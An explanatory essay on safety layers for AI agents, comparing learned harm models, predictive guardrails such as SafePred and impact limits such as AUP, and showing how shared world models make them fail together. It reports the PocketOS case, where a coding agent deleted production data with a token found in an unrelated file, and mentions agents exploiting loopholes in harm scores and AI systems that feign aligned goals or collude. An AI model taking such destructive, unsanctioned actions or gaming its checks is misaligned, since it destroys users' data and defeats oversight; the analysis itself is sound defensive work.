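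Comparisons alone can't establish which harm scores are acceptable, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the judgements equally well. To set a threshold, the company needs separate examples labelled "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose that deleting temporary files has a harm score of −2. Thresholds of 0 and 2 both allow that, but a threshold of 0 blocks deleting the logs or the database, while a threshold of 2 allows deleting the logs. If the labelled examples came from test machines, where logs are disposable, the company could easily choose 2.

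At run time, some harm models score the proposed action in its context, so errors in the agent's notes can affect the score. Others score a description of the predicted result, so the score depends on whatever produced that description. For example, "removes duplicate records" will get a low harm score even if the records are the only copies.

A harm model may also have been used to train the agent, since developers use such scores as rewards and penalties. The agent then learns to favour actions with low harm scores, including those whose scores are too low. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists a related open problem, which is how to ensure that the agent has not found loopholes in learned risk estimates.

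### Forecasting the result

A predictive guardrail first forecasts what an action will lead to and then judges that result. In probabilities,

P(harm) = Σ P(result) × P(harm given that result)

Suppose a deletion has a 10% chance of hitting live data. The probability of harm is 90% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall probability is about 10%, and a 5% threshold blocks the command. If the forecast wrongly puts the chance of hitting live data at 0.1%, the overall probability falls to about 1% and the command passes, even though the harm probabilities for the two outcomes are correct.

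*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent clears logs and so makes a later audit impossible, as happened at the online shop. A classifier could easily pass that command, because clearing logs is routine and the harm comes later.

SafePred starts from written safety policies. A language model extracts them from documents and merges duplicates, and SafePred adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's task. For each proposed action, a language model then does three things in response to a single prompt:

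1. It forecasts the immediate change on the screen and describes the longer-term effect in words, such as an irreversible loss. It does not simulate the later steps one by one.
2. It checks the agent's behaviour and the forecast against the policies and lists any violations.
3. If there are violations, it explains them and suggests a safer action.

The violations determine a risk score, and SafePred blocks an action that scores above 0.7. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. In all four cases that Chen and colleagues present in detail, the blocked action scored 0.8 and its replacement 0.0, so any threshold between those values would have given the same decisions.

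The same model makes the forecast and checks the policies, so a false assumption that the logs have copies elsewhere would affect both steps. The prompt also contains the agent's own reasoning, which could be the source of that assumption.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-using agents. The agent ran on GPT-4o and the guardrail on Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, one of the alternatives, checks actions against policies without forecasting.

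| OS-Harm tasks | No guardrail | Safety prompt only | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with the policies (of 100) | 87 | 95 | 93 | 99 |
| Complied, immediate risks (of 56) | 46 | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| Complied, delayed risks (of 44) | 41 | 44 | 41 | 44 |
| Completed the task (of 100) | 22 | 16 | 24 | 35 |

SafePred did best overall and also helped the agent finish more tasks. But nine of the 12 extra compliant tasks involved immediate risks, where a forecast should matter least, and only three involved delayed risks. A simple safety prompt achieved the same compliance on delayed risks, although the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

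Compliance on delayed risks fell back to about 93% when Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast. It fell by the same amount when they kept the forecast and removed the revised plans, so the results support the whole package more than forecasting alone. In a separate test of labelling single actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred had a good description of the harms it had to detect because the policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, whereas the online shop would have to write its own policies.

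The main failure Chen and colleagues describe is that SafePred sometimes treated hostile instructions on the screen as generic warnings and failed to separate real danger from harmless context. They attribute this to vague policies, which can lead to a wrong risk assessment even when the forecast is correct. They also warn that an optimistic forecast can let delayed harm through. A vague policy weakens only the harm model, because an impact limit doesn't use policies, but an optimistic forecast can cause both to fail if they share it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that even a separate forecast doesn't guarantee a better guardrail.

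Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller version, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 responses by larger models to OS-Harm tasks. With it, the agent complied on 94 of the 100 tasks, but the training data came from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. *DreamGuard* (2026) shares less technology with the agent. It uses a small recurrent network, trained on records of agent behaviour, to keep a running estimate of risk without calling a language model for each forecast.

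### Acting on a cautious bound

SafePred relies on one forecast, whereas Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 keeping several theories of the world and acting on a pessimistic one. Each theory gives a full set of probabilities for what the system will observe and for the results of actions. It starts with a prior weight, which grows or shrinks according to how well the theory predicted the data.

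To evaluate an action, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the agent that is 98% confident it is on a test server gives the "test" theory a weight of 0.98 and the "live" theory a weight of 0.02. The "test" theory puts the probability of harm from a deletion at 0.001, and the "live" theory puts it at 0.95. The weighted average is 0.02, so a guardrail that averages would allow the deletion at a threshold of 0.05. A guardrail that checks unlikely theories separately keeps the "live" theory at α = 0.01 and blocks the deletion. An impact limit based on average beliefs, with a cap of 0.10, allowed the same deletion. The two layers can therefore reach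 different verdicts from identical beliefs if one of them checks unlikely theories separately. At α = 0.05, the guardrail excludes the "live" theory and both layers allow the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. For a prior weight of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.02. The result rests on several assumptions:

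- The true theory is one of a countable set of candidates and starts with a weight above zero. If every theory treats Windows junctions as ordinary folders, even the most cautious one will foresee no harm in following them.
- Somebody has specified what counts as harm, and the system has data that carry information about it. Bengio and colleagues left the production of such data to future work.
- The system can calculate the weights and find the cautious theory. In practice it would need neural networks to approximate both, and the proof does not cover their errors.
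- α is small enough, which is hard to check when nobody knows which theory is true.

A simpler version picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. It requires independent observations from a fixed source, which an agent that changes its surroundings seldom has. Its guarantee holds only after some unknown amount of data.

Bengio and colleagues tried both versions in a toy game with ten options, where too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything. With α near 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory did badly at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

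*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the guardrail so that it withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. For example, raising p, the predicted probability of harm, from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 1.1.

This gives the harm model an inaction baseline, so it shares the impact limit's vulnerability to mistakes about that baseline. If both layers wrongly predict that a scheduled job will delete the records anyway, harm looks equally likely with or without the agent's command. The increase in log-odds and the impact penalty are then both zero, and both layers pass the deletion. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the conservative choice. Their safety proof concerns predictors that underestimate harm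 in a coordinated way across many questions, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

### Placing a given system

A company can place its own harm model in the table below by checking which inputs the model uses to assess harm and where any forecasts come from.

| Design | Base model | Context window | World model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the history (StepGuard, auto mode) | Often from the agent's family | Shared | No explicit forecast | Often labels or answers from language models, whose errors it can inherit |
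| Classifier that reads only the current screen (OSGuard) | Can differ from the agent's | History not shared, but the screen is | No explicit forecast | That of the general-purpose model behind it |
| Cost model | Shared if the agent's model supplies the judgements or the starting network | Shared if it reads the action in context | Shared if it scores the agent's predicted results | Shared if the same judgements trained the agent |
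| Language model that forecasts and scores (SafePred) | Different in the main test | Recent steps and the agent's reasoning | Its own forecast, which the agent's reasoning can influence | That of the language model; for SafePred-8B, also larger models' answers |
| Separate forecasting network (DreamGuard) | Not shared with a language-model agent | Depends on which records it receives | Separate | Shared if its records come from similar agents |
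| Cautious bound over several theories | Depends on how designers approximate the theories | Shared if the agent's notes count as observations | Shared if the impact limit uses the same theories | Shared if both layers learn from the same observations |

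## Tracing errors that reach both layers through one world model

Two layers can depend on the same information even if they come from different companies and use different formulas. For the server agent, that information is often a belief or prediction from its world model. A *dependency map* lists everything each layer needs to score an action and marks the shared items. It can show where joint misses might come from before anyone runs a test, but not how often they will happen.

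### Drawing the map

The company starts with an action from its list of large harmful actions, such as deleting the order database, and then takes three steps:

1. List everything each layer uses to score the action, then everything those inputs depend on. Stop at items that somebody can inspect, such as a command's output, a settings file or a particular trained network.
2. Mark the items that appear on both lists.
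3. For each marked item, think of a specific error and work out what it would do to each score.

It is easy to stop the first step too early. Suppose the impact limit uses a predicted state of the disk and the harm model reads the agent's notes. Both inputs may come from one command that the agent ran on the wrong machine, even though they look separate. Some shared inputs are harder to inspect. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a guardrail that works within the AI model's latent representation, the numbers inside a network that encode its situation. If those numbers encode a mistake, the guardrail starts from the same mistake, which won't appear in any log or settings file.

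The third step might give these results for the server agent:

| Error in a shared input | Impact score | Harm score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the live order database for a test copy | Falls | Falls | Both layers pass the deletion |
| Assuming that a working backup exists | Falls | Falls | Both layers pass the deletion |
| Taking a test copy for the live database | Rises | Rises | Both layers block harmless work |
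| Taking the order history for machine-generated results that would need weeks to reproduce | Stays high | Falls | The impact limit can still block the deletion |
| Expecting a scheduled job to delete the records anyway | Falls | Falls only if the harm model also compares with inaction | Depends on the harm model |

An error that lowers both scores can cause a joint miss. An error that raises both mostly wastes time, but staff who tire of needless blocks may loosen both caps, making later joint misses more likely. If an error moves the scores apart, one layer can still catch what the other misses. The company has to classify errors as well as inputs, because opposite mistakes about the same database have opposite effects.

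Dung and Mai used a similar chart to compare seven alignment techniques. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals or that collude with one another. They marked the technique as vulnerable in 27 of the 49 combinations and its status as unclear in three.

Much of the overlap comes from three techniques that train a model on feedback from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the two that can involve several AI systems are also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three techniques using the standard training process and assuming that judging work is easier than doing it.

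Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, share far fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters the concepts encoded inside a network. The only condition marked as defeating both is a model that generalises dangerously from its safety training.

The table has no row for impact limits, so the company can't look up its own pair of layers. The marks also show only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often. Two techniques with the same mark could still fail on different actions.

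Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and one row of their table, on iterated amplification, conflicts with their text. In this technique, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems. The table lists it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. A company making its own table should write a reason beside each mark so that a second person can catch such errors.

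### A live database mistaken for a copy

Suppose the server agent wants to free space by deleting a database. It is 98% confident that the database is a test copy, but it is the live one. Both layers average over the two possibilities, weighted by the agent's confidence, as Nayebi's belief-based version of AUP does:

expected impact = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.040

expected harm = 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.028

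| | Impact | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the database is live | 1 | 0.9 |
| Score if it is a copy | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Expected score at 98% confidence in a copy | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Expected score at 50% confidence in a copy | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Cap | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both layers allow the deletion because they use the same misplaced 98% confidence. Their arithmetic is correct, and both would block the deletion at 50% confidence.

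If p is the probability that the agent gives to the database being live, the scores are

expected impact = 0.02 + 0.98p

expected harm = 0.01 + 0.89p

The harm model blocks the deletion when p is above about 4.5%, and the impact limit blocks it when p is above about 8.2%. The layers disagree only when p is between those figures.

This makes their failures far from independent. Suppose agents like this one propose 1,000 deletions of live databases. In 900 cases p is above 8.2%, in 10 it is between 4.5% and 8.2%, and in 90 it is below 4.5%. The impact limit misses 100 deletions and the harm model misses 90. Both layers miss the same 90, because the impact limit passes every deletion that the harm model passes. If the failures were independent, both layers would miss only about 9.

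Tighter caps would help only up to a point. Deleting a real test copy has an impact score of 0.02, so the cap has to be higher than that to allow routine cleaning. With a cap of 0.03, the impact limit would block the deletion once p rose above about 1%. An agent that was wrongly 99.5% confident would still get past it.

Averaging also causes problems when the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent is right in 98 of every 100 cases like this, both layers allow all 100 deletions, and two of them destroy live databases. The layers allow them because, in an average, a small chance of an enormous loss counts much the same as a certain small loss.

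All this assumes that the harm model uses the agent's belief. A harm model that blocked every database deletion based on the command alone would stop this one, but it would also stop the agent from deleting test copies. Evidence could raise p in this example, but an agent with no concept of a live database would have no such probability to raise.

### The PocketOS deletion

A mistake about what a command would affect seems to have caused the PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

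The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete volumes.

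A single command then deleted the production data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted those too. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car-rental firms that could no longer find their bookings.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments, or read Railway's documentation on this. The guess fits what the agent did, but the explanation is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't match how it chose the command.

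Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but acknowledged that Railway had made the broadest kind too easy to choose. Railway also kept separate off-site backups for disasters, and it recovered the database. Tom's Hardware reported the recovery and Railway's change to its deletion policy. Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used deleted it immediately. Deletions through that API now have the same delay.

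PocketOS had neither an impact limit nor a learned harm model, but the incident shows a belief that could have made both fail together. If both layers had scored the command on the assumption that it affected only staging, they would have predicted a small change and little harm. The command itself would not have corrected this assumption, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A harm model could still have flagged the deletion because nobody had asked the agent to delete that volume.

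The world model could also have been wrong about recovery. An agent that knew about the 48-hour delay on the dashboard might have expected the same delay through the programming interface. The predicted loss would then have looked reversible, and both scores would have fallen further. The same could have happened if the agent knew that the volume had backups but not that deleting the volume would delete them too.

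Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands without a request, and Crane wrote that both safeguards failed at once. Both sets of rules depended on the same model to apply them, and a dependency map would have marked that model as shared.

The agent in the July 2026 mix-up that Antipov reported also had unrestricted permissions. Abdelwahab wrote that agents often don't grasp the difference between production and staging, or have a wrong model of it. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part in the PocketOS deletion, but both that deletion and the July mix-up fit Abdelwahab's description.

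### Damage that forecasts leave out

A world model can describe the present correctly and still miss later damage. Suppose the server agent changes a setting so that the shop keeps its order records for 90 days instead of seven years. If both layers use a 30-day forecast, the loss falls outside it and neither layer scores it. The forecast length is a shared input, so the map should include it.

Longer forecasts have to assume something about what the agent will do next. The usual inaction rollout assumes it does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then, in the forecast, can't prepare to land. For the server agent, stopping a program to upgrade it would look like shutting it down for good. If both layers use this forecast, both scores will be too high.

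Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's actual way of choosing actions instead. That would remove the exaggeration but make the scores depend on what the agent is expected to do later. If the forecast wrongly predicted that the agent would restore the deleted records, both scores would be too low.

*Butterfly effects* are large consequences of tiny differences, and they are very hard to predict. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has given the example that taking a different route to work may change who is eventually born. If an impact limit counted every such consequence, no action would have a low impact. People avoid this problem by taking responsibility only for effects they could easily have predicted.

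An impact limit could ignore butterfly effects in the same way, but Krakovna warned that a more capable AI system might be able to cause them on purpose. If they carried no penalty, the system could use them to bring about large changes. The easiest remedy Krakovna could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions. The agent couldn't plan to use butterfly effects if it couldn't predict them.

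Limiting the agent's ability to predict makes it less useful, as Krakovna acknowledged. It may also make the agent less safe, because avoiding a side effect usually requires predicting it. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues argued for better impact limits on highly capable predictors instead of limits on prediction. If the weakened model also supplied the harm model's forecasts, both layers would lose the ability to detect delayed damage. That seems a serious drawback for the server agent, because an ordinary mistake with a retention setting is a much more likely danger than a deliberate plan that works through butterfly effects.

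Another possible answer is to compare probabilities rather than two specific futures, an idea Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein. These probabilities average over all the outside disturbances that could affect the result. Restarting a program for two seconds may change which customer gets which order number, and the two futures may drift further apart from there. But the probability that the shop still has its order history next month may be 99.9% with or without the restart. Deleting that history by mistake would lower the probability a great deal.

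In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact limit that used this method. The method would reduce false alarms caused by chaotic detail, but the probabilities would still come from a world model. If that model represented the live database as a copy, the calculated change in probability would be small, and both layers could still miss the deletion.

### How reliable the forecasts are

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested the forecasts of predictive harm models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They did not include an impact limit, so their results concern only one of the two layers. In their main experiments, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their outcomes, which is the arrangement most likely to give the agent and its guardrail the same false beliefs.

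Four models each worked under three conditions:

- The agent had no outside forecast.
- The agent could ask for a forecast and then do as it liked.
- A guardrail checked the forecast for each eligible action and blocked the action if the predicted risk was too high. The agent could then propose another.

The tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work, and IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household jobs. The forecasts followed Chen and colleagues' method in SafePred.

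Optional forecasts made little difference on the office tasks. The agents asked for one in only 25% to 47% of tasks, and the safety score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent oversteps its permissions, changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Compulsory checks worked better:

| Agent | Predictor | Safety without forecast | Safety with compulsory checks | Task completion without forecast | Task completion with compulsory checks |
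|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same model | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Same model | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Same model | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Same model | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 82.3 |

The checks raised the safety score in every row, but they used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text a language model processes. The share of household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

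The Qwen agent's safety score rose more when its own model was the predictor (8.3 points) than when the predictor was Gemini (2.7) or DeepSeek (3.7). This counts against the assumption that using a different model as the predictor is enough to fix shared errors. It doesn't show that sharing a model is harmless, because the score combines many kinds of violation and doesn't identify which mistakes the agent and predictor had in common. The predictors may also have differed in quality.

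To measure reliability directly, the researchers gave recorded tasks to seven prediction models. Each model predicted whether the current action or a later one would break a safety rule, looking at up to six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. The researchers calculated accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct, and recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged.

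Accuracy often stayed fairly high while recall was poor. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky and a predictor flags one of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 96% but its recall is 20%. A company that looked only at accuracy could install a harm model that misses most of the actions it is meant to stop.

For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action. With Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks, it stayed below its first-action level at every later step, whichever rules and forecasting method the researchers used. On the household tasks, recall recovered at later steps in some cases. Recall also stayed comparatively steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict what happens in agents' surroundings, when it judged later steps directly.

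This test was harder than predicting the effects of one command because the predictor also had to anticipate what the agent would do next. A plausible forecast could count as wrong because the recorded agent had acted differently. Even so, the fall in recall suggests that a predictive harm model would miss delayed damage more often than immediate damage. An impact limit that used the same long forecasts could make many of the same errors.

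The researchers also replaced the forecast with the actual result of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Compared with the usual required forecasts, this raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. The other two models' scores barely changed, with Qwen going from 85.1 to 84.7 and GLM from 74.5 to 73.8. Wrong predictions about the next step therefore explain only some of the remaining violations. An agent can also take a step that is safe in itself and break a rule later.

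Another experiment reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 with task completion of 4.7. The safety scores were probably high because the agents could do very little and so had few chances to break a rule. A higher safety score with a predictive guardrail is therefore poor evidence that the guardrail's forecasts are correct, unless the agent also completes its tasks.

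Good predictions don't guarantee useful interventions either. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports on a critic, a language model that predicts when an agent is about to fail. Its AUROC on recorded tasks was 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it gave a random failed run a higher risk of failure than a random successful one. When the critic could intervene, one agent's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed.

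The Harbin researchers describe several cases in which an agent used a forecast as reassurance. In one, the agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast because filing the report would be irreversible. The predictor forecast no violation, so the agent filed it. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases, which neither the agent nor the predictor had flagged. The agent had treated the forecast as a second opinion, but the predictor had based it on context from the agent's own work.

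## Checking whether both layers rely on the same concepts

Two layers with separate world models can still miss the same harmful action if neither model contains the concept needed to recognize the harm. A dependency map won't reveal this, because the layers share no faulty part. An impact limit would avoid the problem if it didn't depend on human values or on a particular way of describing the world, and Turner argued in 2018 that a good limit should depend on neither.

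### The case for leaving values and concepts out

An impact limit is a safeguard in case attempts to teach machines values fail. Turner argued that a limit relying on learned values would fail along with them, and would be wrong by at least as much as those values were. Turner's example of a suitable measure was the share of originally accessible states that the agent can still reach. An unsuitable measure would be a neural network that takes two descriptions of the world and scores how much "bad change" separates them. Such a network is very nearly a learned harm model, so adding it to a harm model would give little extra protection.

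Turner also wanted the measure to give roughly the same answer however the agent represents the world. An agent that represents a server as files and one that represents it as blocks of data should calculate about the same impact for the same command. This property would be the strongest case for independence, because a concept missing from training could disable the harm model without disabling the limit too. Later in 2018 Turner gave attainable utility preservation (AUP) a tick on both requirements, where a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true".

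On 31 July 2020 Turner withdrew this way of grading impact measures and pointed readers to Turner's series of posts, *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). The series replaces the checklist with an explanation of impact in which an event affects people to the extent that it changes their ability to get what they want. Catastrophes come mainly from agents that gain power in order to pursue badly chosen goals, so designers should penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal.

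That penalty doesn't use human values either, so Turner's argument against shared failures still applies. But the penalty covers only gains in power. It wouldn't penalize an agent for deleting the online shop's order database by mistake, because the agent gains no power by doing so.

### What a value-free measure would count

In the 2019 discussion where Dai raised the problem of side effects, Turner asked other researchers why they doubted that impact measures would help. Several of their answers were about concepts.

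Krakovna worried mainly that a value-free measure would mostly register things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. If AUP's auxiliary goals are random, most of them will reward some arrangement of molecules. An agent that can't perceive molecules avoids this problem, because all the arrangements look the same to it. But an agent that perceived only what people notice would also overlook a poisonous gas. Krakovna doubted that anyone could filter out the irrelevant factors automatically, and said in the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure is probably never both value-free and useful.

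Krakovna accepted one exception to the objection, a limit whose only auxiliary goal is for the agent to stay switched on. Such a limit needs few concepts, so it would share few with a harm model. But it would miss most of what the shop worries about, because an agent can stay switched on without the order database.

Krakovna did not think it was very important in itself for an impact measure to be value-free. The measure only has to be easier to build than a full model of human values, and some information about preferences can enter through the representation or the weights on different options. One existing method infers what people care about from the state they have left the world in, without asking them. It would infer from nightly copies of a database on the shop's servers that somebody wants to keep the database. It would also treat a file that nobody had backed up as unimportant,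 which would be wrong if staff simply forgot to back it up.

Daniel Filan, the AI researcher who hosts AXRP, thought a workable impact measure would need a representation very close to the one people use to judge outcomes, because any computer that does important work changes the physical world in countless ways. Getting that representation might take about as much human input as learning values, in which case developers could drop the impact measure. Filan described this as more an impression than a belief, and could not give a central example of the failure when Turner asked for one.

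The pseudonymous writer Vaniver said that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts don't rely on each other. Vaniver had learned from relative reachability how value-laden an ontology must be before a count of states means anything. For example, suppose a server's ontology has one state for "database present" and nine for "database deleted", which differ in how the freed space is arranged. Deleting the database makes one of the ten states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1. If the ontology instead divides "database present" into 81 states according to which records are available, the same deletion makes 81 of 90 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.9. To get the larger penalty, somebody has to decide that differences between records deserve more states than differences between empty spaces.

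Vaniver also saw an opportunity to ask people how different two scenarios are, instead of which is better, and to train an ontology on the answers. Those answers would be different data from the harm model's labels, but if the same people supplied both, they would probably overlook the same things each time.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, doubted that a measure could be free of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. A penalty that always outweighs the reward for acting satisfies nearly all of Turner's 2018 requirements, because the agent does nothing. Shah also imagined a world in which people cared enormously about beating machines at games. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading Go players, would have been a catastrophe there, and a measure with no information about values couldn't have detected it. Turner answered that people could still switch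 the program off, and that real catastrophes destroy the ability to pursue many different goals. Shah agreed that the example was extreme and that the general claim was unproved, but the claim is still a reasonable challenge to any new proposal.

Turner expected AUP to discourage many actions that people dislike, because disapproval makes them more likely to switch the agent off, and AUP penalises changes in that likelihood. Shah replied that if this effect is strong, AUP is really a way of learning values. Turner answered that the method needs no value-learning input. The formula doesn't, but the agent still has to predict what people will object to. If the shop uses one language model to predict staff reactions and to score harm, a mistake about what staff care about can lower both the AUP penalty and the harm score.

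### Impact as a change in what agents can do

Turner thought that many of these objections wrongly treated impact as a property of the world's state. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues that a $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who doesn't know what matter is made of. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach is a huge change of state, but it affects nobody. Relative reachability would penalize that rearrangement very heavily, because the agent could no longer reach any of the states it could have reached before. AUP would barely penalize it.

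These examples are good evidence against measures that only compare states. AUP can avoid a list of objects by defining its auxiliary goals over what the agent will observe. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered such goals because an agent's possible observations stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc found them unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world, and observations are only a proxy that it might manipulate. This is less of a problem for auxiliary goals because nobody needs the agent to achieve them.

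An agent whose auxiliary goals are defined over observations still depends on its world model's concepts, because it has to predict those observations. Suppose an auxiliary goal rewards displaying last year's orders on the screen. To work out how a deletion would affect its ability to achieve that goal, the agent must predict whether it could still display the orders afterwards, and it can only predict this using the concepts in its world model.

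*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which a robot's path leads past a bucket of water beside a swimming pool. Knocking the bucket into the pool would be a trivial loss if the water was ordinary, but a serious one if it was special to somebody. Turner replied that the robot could walk round the bucket, because spilling it would disturb most auxiliary goals. Armstrong answered that some tasks require spilling it, and that an agent that refused to harm any goal somebody might conceivably have could never act.

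Krakovna then explained that AUP gives the same answer across all representations that distinguish any two situations people value differently. If a representation merges such situations, AUP can't count a move between them as an impact, and a representation with only one state always gives an impact of zero. Too much detail also causes problems. If people care whether a vase is intact but not about its colour, a representation that separates blue vases from green ones allows random goals that reward only blue vases, so repainting a vase counts as an impact.

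Krakovna concluded that an impact measure gives stable results only if designers define it over the coarsest representation that still separates things people value differently. A measure with no information about values provides no way to check whether its representation meets this condition. Turner largely accepts the condition in a 2019 post, writing that an ontology is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about".

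Turner called Krakovna's account of the bucket problem cogent but disagreed about what a limit has to do. In Turner's view, if the limit stops an agent from taking power away from people, they can correct the agent's lesser mistakes. That may be a good answer for an AI system that might seize control, but it is a weak one for the server agent, because many of the large harms are like losing the special water, and controlling the agent won't bring back lost records.

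Shah's distinction between Turner's theory and Turner's method, AUP, explains much of the remaining disagreement. The theory measures impact on people by what they want. AUP has no information about what they want, so it uses a set of other goals as substitutes. The examples of the bonus and the unreachable stars support the theory but don't show that the substitutes work. Turner was also more confident in the theory, giving a 95% chance at the end of the series that it describes how people feel impact, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for less-than-human agents across an extremely wide range of real tasks.

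In the SafeLife experiments, AUP reduced side effects without any information about values, but much of the benefit depended on the trained encoder. AUP therefore needed a good representation even in a small game, which has far fewer irrelevant details than a company's network.

### The only copy

Suppose the server agent is clearing space on a 400-gigabyte disk. It represents each file by name, type, size and age, and it tracks how much space is free, but it has no way to represent that a file is the only copy. One of the files is a two-gigabyte archive of old orders that exists nowhere else.

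The impact limit uses AUP with four auxiliary goals, each with an attainable value of 10 if the agent does nothing. One goal rewards having an archive like this one on the disk. To this agent, any file with the same name, type, size and age would do just as well, and it could quickly make one. It therefore predicts that deleting the archive would lower the value of that goal only from 10 to 9.8:

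impact = 0.2 / 40 = 0.005

With a cap of 0.10, the deletion passes. If the world model tracked what files contained and where else that content was stored, it would predict that the agent could never restore the archive. The value would fall to 0, the impact would be 10/40 = 0.25, and the limit would block the deletion.

The harm model learned from 1,000 past deletions of old archives. In 980 cases another copy existed and nobody minded. The other 20 destroyed the only copy. If the two groups have similar names, types, sizes and ages, the most accurate score the harm model can give any of them is

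harm = 20 / 1,000 = 0.02

A cap of 0.05 lets all 1,000 deletions through, including the 20 harmful ones.

In this case, the harm score is already as accurate as the four features allow. Another million examples described by the same features would leave it at 0.02, and a cap below 0.02 would also block the 980 harmless deletions. More data would help only if it included a new feature, such as the number of other copies. Mistaking a live database for a copy is a different kind of error, because more evidence could have corrected it.

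Both layers can lack the same concept even if they don't share a network or a forecast. Two suppliers could train separate models on server logs that record file names and sizes but not whether a copy of each file exists. Neither model could then learn from its logs to distinguish files that have copies from files that don't.

Either layer could prevent the joint miss if it had the missing information. For the impact limit, an auxiliary goal of displaying the archive's exact contents would be enough, even without an explicit concept of an only copy, provided the world model could predict whether those contents would still exist. This counts in Turner's favour, because the limit could detect the loss without any information about why people want old orders.

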